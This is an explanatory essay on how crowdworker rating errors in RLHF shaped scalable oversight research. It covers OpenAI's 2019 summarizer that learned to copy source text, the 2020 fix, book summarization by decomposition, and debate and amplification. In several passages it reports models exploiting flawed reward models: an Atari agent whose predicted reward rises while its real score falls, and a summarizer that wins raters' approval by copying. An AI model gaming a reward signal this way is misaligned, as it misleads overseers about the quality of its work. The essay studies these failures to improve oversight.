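# How the failures of non-expert raters shaped research on scalable oversight

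## How human ratings train language models, and why raters get things wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models adopted it because a model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt in any plausible way, whether or not the result is true or useful. They pay people to say which of the model's outputs are better, then train the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. The literature calls these people raters, labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Many are contractors hired through a vendor or a freelancing platform.

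Raters often could not check what they were judging, such as a claim about a subject they had never studied or a summary of a book they had not read. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when the model knows or can do more than its supervisor, and researchers in this field have treated such cases as early examples of the problem. Whether they are good examples depends on why the ratings were wrong, because a bad rating can come from a limit that all people share or from a contractor who was rushed and had only two sentences of instructions.

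### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, includes a post by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach the next day. In one model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary mentions that this is his first date, that he will cycle there and that he is nervous. If a rater reads the post and picks the second summary, that comparison is all the rater contributes in the basic method.

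The comparison then helps to train a reward model, a network that takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number. Say it currently gives the two summaries 0.4 and 1.2. The difference between the numbers yields a predicted probability that the rater prefers the second:

$$P = \sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Here, this widens the gap between the two numbers a little. If the rater had picked the other summary, training would have narrowed the gap. After tens of thousands of comparisons (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832), the reward model can predict fairly well which of two unfamiliar summaries a rater would choose.

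Finally the language model writes summaries of further posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. No person needs to read these. The full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ includes a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_0$. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the process.

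The loop was in use before it was applied to language. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to 2011 work on learning from preferences; the name RLHF came about a decade later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep networks with hired raters. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Most of the tasks needed at most a few hours of this feedback. The paper describes the feedback as non-expert. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task, since the term means they lack the knowledge or access needed to judge that task unaided. For much of this work, the contractors knew all they needed to, because anyone can see that a robot has fallen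 over.

### Random error and consistent error

Some rater mistakes do far less harm to training than others. Suppose careful raters would pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, but a faulty interface flips a quarter of all choices at random. The better answer now wins 65% of the time. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the choices turns a preference of $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, which stays on the same side of one half as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The reward model therefore still learns to prefer the better answer, but it needs more data. In the example, the margin over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 15, and detecting a margin half the size takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

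Suppose instead that the raters cannot check facts and lean towards whichever answer reads more smoothly. The reward model will learn, correctly, that raters prefer smooth answers, and collecting more comparisons will only measure that preference more exactly. The language model is then trained to score well with the reward model, which rates fluent false answers above clumsy true ones, so the raters' error becomes part of what the model is trained to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluency among the common errors in preference data, along with the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful.

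Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same contrast for raters whose judgement shifts under stress. Independent errors centred on a stable preference average out, but a shift in one direction remains after averaging, even when every rater works alone. Their claim about stress is a hypothesis, and they have proposed an audit but not yet run it, but the arithmetic applies to any shared leaning. The usual quality check, the agreement rate, measures how often two people give the same judgement, so it can miss a shared leaning because raters with the same blind spot tend to agree.

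Both kinds of error appeared in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues designed their method on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. On most games, the contractors' labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels from a program that read the true game score, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's labels. Noise looks like the reason for the shortfall, though the researchers also suspected that contractors were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. The following year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that human feedback failed in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands long exploration. This was partly because of noise, and partly because the contractors penalized the character's death, although the game takes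 no points away for it. Their judgement wasn't careless, but it pulled the reward model away from the score in a consistent direction.

Training then makes the problem worse, because the agent learns whatever behavior the reward model overrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a plot from the Atari work in which a new agent trains against a reward model that no longer receives corrections. The predicted reward rises while the real game score plummets.

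Experiments with language have mostly confirmed that reward models can tolerate random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers does not affect performance, up to a point. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark where guessing earns about 0.5, and one trained with 75% random labels scored 0.722. The model learned essentially nothing only when every label was random. Random labels lowered scores more on harder chat questions and reasoning than on safety questions.

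These experiments probably understate the harm done by real raters' errors, which are not random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in one public set of human comparisons at about 39% and describes it as depending on the question, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Reward models can memorize the erroneous patterns, which the language model then exploits. The rule that random error mostly increases the amount of data needed is therefore fair for slips of attention, but much less safe for mistakes that cluster on the questions raters find hard.

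### Three causes of a wrong rating

A rater may lack the knowledge a question requires. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of deciding whether an injury counts as medical malpractice, which can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Even with plenty of time and good pay, a careful layperson would have little to go on, while someone with the right training might settle the question quickly.

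Other raters know enough but lack time or access to what they are judging. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips raters compared may have been confusing and hard to evaluate. Expertise in Qbert would not have shown raters what the clips left out. The researchers noticed that longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari games because they gave more context.

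The remaining cause is poor instructions, incentives or quality control from whoever organizes the work. In the same study, one simulated robot made irregular progress because a single contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule. Good instructions can help a lot. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the human feedback then beat feedback computed from the task's true reward. The best-known language model failure caused by poor organization is OpenAI's 2019 summarizer, which learned to copy sentences from its source because its raters liked the result. Poor incentives can make a rating useless. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) points out that human knowledge workers increasingly hand their tasks to chatbots, which defeats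 the purpose of asking a human.

In practice, the causes overlap. A contractor who has three minutes to rate a long document lacks time, but that limit was also a choice made by whoever designed the task. It is usually impossible to tell from a bad rating which cause was at work. Researchers can find out by giving raters what they lack, preferably one thing at a time, and checking whether the ratings improve.

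### When a failure says something about people in general

A rating failure is evidence about human oversight in general only if it persists when the best available people do the task with the relevant knowledge, enough time, access to the material, clear instructions and a reason to care about being right. If it disappears under those conditions, the cause was the particular contractors or their working arrangements. That is clearly true of the irregular robot and probably true of Qbert.

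The methods that oversight researchers propose depend on this distinction. Irving and Askell compare the judges that AI training needs with "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and whose skill improved with practice. They hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges" in the same way, and warn that a random person with no training might reward convincing fallacies. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) treats expert judgement as an upper bound on the supervision people can give. In its design, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and researchers use experts or known answers to score the result.

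If a mistake goes away only when a specialist spends a day on each comparison, a laboratory that needs 60,000 comparisons still has a serious problem, though more money or cheaper checking would ease it. The harder limitation is that the test needs someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Irving and Askell expect some questions to require more fields of expertise than any one person has, and perhaps, with advanced enough AI, deeper expertise than any human has. No better rater exists for those questions, so experiments can only study them indirectly, through easier questions whose answers are known.

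### The proposals of 2016 to 2018

The term "scalable oversight" originally described the problem of having too little time to supervise. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants it to do whatever they would approve of after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can inspect that often, so training has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot that scores well on visible dirt may sweep the mess under a rug. The owner knows what a clean office is but lacks the time to check for one. Bowman and colleagues later defined the term as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, which is a different problem because more hours of inspection may not help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)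 gives both definitions and adds that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Three proposals of 2018 addressed tasks that a person cannot judge directly. All of them use AI to help the person who supervises AI.

In the version of amplification that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into one answer. The model then trains to imitate that answer, and copies of the improved model answer the easier questions in the next round. The researchers tested this on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They state that the results give no evidence about whether people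 can break up interesting real tasks.

In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers and a less informed judge decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of any of this, but only has to assess the point where the argument stops. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper calls an empirical matter. In the paper's main experiment, the judge was a neural network that classified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opposing debaters chose them.

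Recursive reward modeling trains models on human feedback, then uses them to help people judge the output of other models. Leike and colleagues describe a user who wants to train a model to write a fantasy novel but cannot read every draft. Other models, also trained on the user's feedback, help the user judge the novel by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They call it an open question whether the assisting models' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next.

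OpenAI's summarization work with paid raters dates from 2019 and 2020, so the raters' failures there cannot have prompted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016, or the three proposals, which appeared between May and November 2018. Debate in natural language was still out of reach in 2018 because, as Irving and colleagues noted, open-ended dialogue models remained far from human performance. The proposals were based on the difficulty of tasks such as managing an economy, reading machine code, or judging a change to an ecosystem whose effects arrive years later. Their reasoning would hold even if every contractor were diligent and well paid.

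Rater failures on language tasks therefore did not create the scalable oversight agenda. It was not entirely independent of rater failures, though, since several of the researchers behind it had worked with contractors on Atari and knew how feedback could go wrong there. The agenda lacked evidence from people. In February 2019, Irving and Askell were still proposing that humans play the debaters as well as the judge, because machines were not yet good enough to debate.

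## Summaries that copied the source: the 2019 failure and the 2020 repair

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues provided evidence from people judging language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they applied the training loop from the Atari work to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Some of them had also written the debate and amplification proposals, and they saw this work as a step towards those methods, which need models that can use language. Raters supplied by Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four outputs at a time.

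The model did well on simple style tasks. The team used about 5,000 choices by raters to train it to continue a passage of fiction more happily or with more physical detail, and raters then preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 choices, but the resulting model copied text from the source.

### A model that mostly copied

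The researchers trained one summarizer on Reddit posts and another on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They tested each on 1,024 texts, asking three raters per text to choose between the model's summary and a reference summary written by a person. The majority chose the model's summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

A fairly small summarization model from 2019 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though its results, taken at face value, made it much better at summarizing than people. It did have some skill in choosing what to copy. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". That skill may not have come from the raters at all, since the original model, before training on their judgments,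 also skipped such openings. Raters even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summaries on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The team also trained a version that started from a model taught to imitate human summaries. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. On 80% of posts and 74% of articles, raters preferred the version that copied more.

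### Why copying won

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations, the first being that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Under the written instructions, which were only a few lines long, a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text. The news version also warned against quotations that don't appear word for word in the article. Neither version mentioned copying. A sentence lifted from an article is usually still true, whereas the models of 2019 paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running sentences together. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the model that copied heavily was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the model that copied less was accurate on 11 and 20. A rater who followed the instructions carefully could easily have preferred the copied summaries.

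That doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that a rater can spot a copied sentence in seconds, but has to read the article to judge a paraphrase. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters want to work as fast as possible, and they can do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers disagreed with the raters' choices because they thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the message better.

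The 2019 paper was probably too hard on its raters. The Reddit references were whatever the poster typed under "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and one of the paper's own samples condenses a long, emotional post about a musician to "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater who prefers three copied sentences to that summary isn't being careless.

The news references had problems as well, which OpenAI found a year later. Stiennon and colleagues' better-trained raters in 2020 also scored the first three sentences of a news article above the reference, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Surprised, the researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the copied opening at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because their writers assumed readers had seen the headline, and ten of the 20 contained information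 that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided that the raters had been reasonable. Length accounted for part of the gap, since the copied openings were 50% longer, but they kept a small lead after adjusting for it.

The 84% result on news therefore overstates how badly the raters did. The Reddit result is stronger evidence that they judged poorly. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences to the reference on 97% of posts, whereas in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit. But the two results aren't fully comparable, because the 2020 team had discarded very short references, which would have included the one about Emma.

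### What the agreement rates suggest

In the main text of the 2019 paper, a researcher and a rater pick the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, and two researchers do so about 60% of the time. The paper's appendix instead gives 38% for a researcher and a rater, and 46% for two raters. The appendix is probably right, because the main text's figure for the sentiment task also matches the appendix's figure for two raters. The table uses the appendix's figures for 2019. For 2020, it uses the set of comparisons with the most ratings by researchers.

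| Who picks the same output | Happy continuations, 2019 (best of four) | Reddit summaries, 2019 (best of four) | Reddit summaries, 2020 (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessers | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% | 69% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |

If the raters were trying to apply the researchers' standard and simply made more mistakes, they would agree with a researcher more often than with another rater, because the researcher makes fewer mistakes. That is the pattern for happy continuations. For Reddit summaries in 2019, raters instead agreed with each other more often than with researchers, as one would expect if many raters were using a rule that the researchers were not. This evidence is weak, since the researchers checked only 100 questions per task and an eight-point gap could be chance. The summaries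 also came from the original model, which copied only some of the time. But by 2020 raters agreed with researchers more often than with each other, and that gap is well outside the margin of error.

### Why quality control missed the problem

Ziegler and colleagues believed at first that raters had to judge the model's outputs while it was still training (online collection), so that the reward model could keep up with it. Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return an answer. Its *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes the challenge as maintaining quality without having raters check each other's work.

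Scale mixed hidden test questions into the freelancers' work. A few trusted raters learned the task from the instructions, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It dropped freelancers who did badly on those questions. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it works poorly against a shortcut that the trusted raters also use, because the shortcut then produces the answer Scale counts as correct. Scale sometimes also checked against the researchers' answers, but only a small number of them.

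Speed also caused problems. The test questions used outputs from the original model, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as training changed the model's writing. By the time the system identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had finished.

An earlier design, which asked for scores from 1 to 10, had been even easier to game. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a rater could pass the filter with a simple strategy.

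Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and that online collection had lowered it. They planned instead to collect comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, so that each batch could take much longer to come back and there would be time to check it.

### The repair

The 2020 project followed that plan and changed how the raters worked. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a workforce of about 80 contractors, hired through outside vendors and paid by the hour rather than per summary. Hourly pay gave them less reason to rush, though the team did set a minimum speed.

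Before writing any instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and talked through the disagreements. The resulting instructions ranked the qualities of a good summary roughly by importance, with faithfulness to the essence of the post at the top and matching the post's style at the bottom. New contractors then went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some of these posts, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

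The rating task also changed. Before seeing the post, a rater read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. The rater then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

The team kept monitoring raters after training. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters and show them where they differed. Researchers sometimes rated the same comparisons to see how far each rater's judgments had drifted from the researchers' own. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The team dismissed the weakest performers and kept good ones for the length of the project.

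An accident in the 2019 project shows the value of giving raters a way to reach researchers, such as the chat room. A bug reversed the sign of the reward in the task about happy continuations. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

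### How much the repair achieved

Agreement between raters and researchers went from 38% (or 46%, by the main text) to 77%, but much of that rise comes from the change in format. With two options instead of four, random guessing is right half the time instead of a quarter. A rough correction divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate expected from guessing. Corrected agreement between two researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, which suggests that the two tasks were about equally hard. Between a rater and a researcher, it was 0.17 in 2019 and 0.54 in 2020. The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, but someone facing four options can often rule out two, so the exact values mean little. It's safer to compare raters with researchers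 within each year. Raters agreed with researchers far less than researchers agreed with each other in 2019, and about as much in 2020.

The 77% and 73% are within each other's margin of error, so the raters were level with the researchers rather than ahead of them. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement was evidently about how to weigh one fault against another, which people can settle by talking.

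The summaries also improved, though not only because of better raters. The 2019 model had 774 million parameters, while the main 2020 models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the Reddit experiment with open models and found that the gains from this kind of training grow with model size. The 2020 team also filtered the posts, set a minimum length, and started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries.

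That starting point matters a great deal for copying. In 2020, feedback reduced the larger model's overlap with the post only slightly, from 49% of its word pairs to 46%. The 2019 model with the same kind of starting point had already copied few whole sentences from Reddit posts, despite learning from the old raters, so the limited copying in 2020 can't simply be credited to the new ones. Separating the causes would require training identical models on hasty and careful ratings, which neither project did. The agreement rates, which returned to the researchers' standard, are better evidence for the repair than anything about the summaries.

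The evaluation was also circular. In a forum discussion of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a commenter objected that the people who judged the final models had also supplied the training ratings, so it was no surprise that they liked the result. Ziegler and colleagues had called the same practice "perilous" in 2019. For the 2020 paper, researchers also rated some of the final comparisons and agreed with the contractors 73% of the time, which partly answers the objection.

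Raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate against the human summaries from 70% to 65%. The reward model shared the raters' preference and exaggerated it. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then measured how often human judges and the larger reward model chose the improved version. Both chose it 89% of the time when the edit made the summary longer, but when the edit made it shorter, the humans chose it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. Whether preferring length is a mistake depends on what the summary is for, since a longer one covers more of the post.

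The 2019 failure came mainly from poor organization, one of the three possible causes of bad ratings. Nobody needed special knowledge to summarize a Reddit post, and the whole text was on the screen. The raters lacked a clear standard and a reason to read carefully. Providing both took thousands of hours of contractors' time and much of the researchers' own. The repair also depended on the researchers being able to read the posts and decide what a good summary was, because the project defined quality as their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues warned that defining quality this way would often be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

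### Voting and shared errors

A cheaper remedy is to ask several raters the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three raters each pick the right summary 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.373 + 0.435 \approx 0.81$$

When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on part of their training data, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to only 77%.

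Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the researchers' own answers. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and their errors are independent, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect panel would match a researcher only about 84% of the time. On the same assumptions, a single rater is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, which is very close to the 77% the team saw.

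Shared errors would also produce a figure close to 77%, so that figure alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. If a shortcut misled every rater on 20% of comparisons, and each rater were independently right 90% of the time on the rest, one rater would be right on 72% of all comparisons and a majority of three on 78%. Even a thousand raters would reach only 80%, because voting can't correct mistakes that every rater makes.

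A better clue comes from the comparisons that researchers had rated most heavily, where panels of at least three raters agreed with researchers 84% of the time, up from 78% for a single rater. Noise in the researchers' own ratings keeps agreement from going much higher, which leaves little room for errors common among the raters but not the researchers. Agreement rates would not reveal errors that both groups shared.

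Voting does harm when most raters are wrong. If only 40% of raters would notice that a smooth summary gets a fact wrong, a single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. As the panel grows, it is wrong more often but looks more trustworthy, because repeated votes keep giving the same answer. Taking majorities of three probably also inflated the headline result of 2019. If every rater had an 88% chance of preferring the model's summary on every Reddit post, a majority of three would prefer it 96% of the time.

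For most of its training data, OpenAI collected one rating per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. This was reasonable if most of the remaining errors were random and would average out over many posts. In line with that view, dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and keeping low-confidence ratings worked better than discarding them.

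### Asking what is wrong instead of which is better

Some disagreement between raters arises because the question asks them to choose between two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post about a woman with no mother in her life who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. She fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly states that she is unsure whether to try dresses on. The other mentions only that she may cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

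The seven may all have been careful. They had to decide whether an inaccuracy is worse than an omission, and they submitted only their choice, with no record of either fault. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2019. They struggled to make these trade-offs consistently even when they did the rating themselves, and the ambiguity made it hard to tell an honest rater from a bad one.

They proposed asking raters to describe the problems with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem matters most and still agree that the other has found a real one. In the wedding example, one rater could write that the woman never doubts whether to try on dresses, and another that the shorter summary omits the bridal party. Anyone with the post can confirm both statements. A written answer is also harder to fake than a choice, since a rater who only checks for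 copied sentences would have little to write about what is wrong with a faithful paraphrase.

This is an early form of critique, a written statement of a specific flaw in an output. OpenAI later trained models to write critiques. Written reasons had already helped in the 2020 project. When the contractors seemed to be overrating summaries copied from the openings of news articles, the researchers read their explanations and found that the reference summaries were at fault.

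## Books too long for raters to read

The 2020 fix depended on short texts, because raters had to read each post before comparing its summaries. For its next summarization project, OpenAI chose texts too long for raters to read in full for every comparison. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to summarize whole books. Most were novels, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words.

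"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" relied on task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones until a person can judge each of them. The idea came from the 2018 proposals for amplification and recursive reward modeling. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had led those papers, managed the book summarization team.

### One tree, level by level

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model summarizes each passage. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text, which the same model summarizes. This repeats until one summary remains. An average book has about 200 passages, and reducing them to one summary usually takes four rounds of summarizing.

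*Romeo and Juliet* is a conveniently small example. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the total word counts for OpenAI's published summary tree, which reduces the play from 25,433 words to 116. Dividing those totals by the number of summaries gives roughly how much text a rater would see at each level.

| Level | What the rater reads | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom (72 summaries) | About 350 words of the play | Summaries of about 80 words |
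| Middle (7 summaries) | About ten bottom-level summaries, some 830 words | Summaries of about 100 words |
| Top (1 summary) | All seven middle-level summaries, 692 words | Summaries of about 116 words |

Raters also see the most recent summaries from earlier in the book, so they have some idea of the story so far. But the rater at the top reads none of Shakespeare's text. Raters have instructions to judge a summary only against its direct input, even when that input is a summary and might contain mistakes.

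Training followed the same loop as in 2020, except that the raters wrote the summaries that the model first learned to imitate. The researchers began with the opening passages of books, because rating the upper levels is of little use until the summaries below them are passable. One version trained only on each book's opening passages and the single summary that combined them. It summarized whole books about as well as a version trained on every level.

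### What the tree saved

Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. Writing a summary within the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including reading. The claim that whole-book data would take over 50 times as long per data point comes from dividing 13 hours by 15 minutes, which gives 52. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books.

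The factor of 50 is based on a rater reading a book and writing one summary. Someone who has finished a book could also compare many summaries of it. If a reader makes 20 comparisons at five minutes each, each one takes about 41 minutes including its share of the reading time, while a comparison in the tree takes three to five. The saving is then closer to tenfold, though a reward model probably learns less from 20 comparisons about one novel than from 20 about different novels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reading time could be spread this way, but they found it hard to get several distinct summaries of one book from the same person.

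More importantly, each judgement in the tree stays about the same size as books get longer, whereas a rater who reads the whole book needs twice as long for a book twice as long. A book ten times as long adds only about one more level to the tree. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* called this scaling the main point for alignment, because oversight has to keep working on tasks where it isn't practical for people to judge even one complete example.

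### Good steps and worse books

To test the finished summaries, the researchers did pay people to read whole books. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and assigned two raters to each. Each rater read the book, wrote a summary, and then scored the models' summaries and the other rater's. The books had to be new because GPT-3 had already learned about many older ones in training. When the researchers changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

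In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, similar to the average score for human summaries, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. They often read like lists of events and mixed up characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he had been president.

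The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step of the tree. A passage from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this can happen. Someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage, and wrote that it was a marriage proposal.

A rater at the next level would see a marriage proposal in the input. A summary that repeated it would count as accurate, and one that left it out could lose marks for omitting something important. The ratings would therefore reward the model for passing the mistake on. Even small error rates add up. If each step reports a detail correctly 95% of the time and no later step repairs a mistake, the detail is still correct after four steps about 81% of the time.

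A different design would have avoided some of these problems. Wu and colleagues say that, ideally, raters would have judged each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something seemed wrong. They chose the simpler design because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and because the alternative would have complicated the software and made the raters' job harder.

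Looking things up would not help with everything in a novel. A clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters can build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears from the tree of summaries even though no single step is wrong.

### Time, not ability

In an appendix on mistakes, Wu and colleagues blame the design of the task rather than the raters. They thought they should have started with shorter passages, because the reward model learned less well from the ones they used than it had from Reddit posts. They also regretted having raters work through a book's opening passages in one sitting, which saved time but meant that raters knew more of the story than the model had been given.

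Many of the raters had worked on the 2020 project, and they again received hourly pay and detailed feedback. Better instructions seem to have fixed their earlier preference for longer summaries. Under the new guidelines, raters judged which summary made better use of its length, and length had no significant effect on their ratings. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, but the fault there was in the material.

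When these raters had time to read the books, they agreed about which model summary was better in nearly 80% of comparisons. Their problem had been a lack of time. Later experiments on debate and sandwiching deliberately created the same problem by limiting how much of a story people could read.

Checking a summary takes time even for someone who has already read the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. Each checked about 120 claims from five AI summaries of the book, with the full text at hand. The work still took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book. Refuting half of the false claims the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning, such as inferring from a scene that a character was being protective, not hostile.

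Lack of time, rather than ability, is a fair explanation of why OpenAI's raters couldn't judge book summaries directly, but even careful readers with enough time miss some errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), which used much shorter texts, human checkers caught 93% of the easy errors in story summaries but did worse on the hard ones. An automated method using GPT-4 seemed to find more of the hard errors.

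### Tasks that nobody could judge whole

Decomposition is meant to eventually help with tasks that no person could judge even with unlimited time. For that to work, people have to be able to judge every step, and good steps have to add up to a good result. The book project is encouraging about the first requirement but discouraging about the second, because the individual steps scored better than the summaries of whole books. The researchers learned this only because people could read the books. On a task that no human could judge, they would have had only the scores for the steps.

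Summarizing a book is also unusually easy to split into smaller tasks, because a program can cut the text by length and each smaller task is again a summary. Wu and colleagues contrast this with writing a report on climate change interventions, where someone first has to think of useful questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. They leave open how many real tasks can be split this way.

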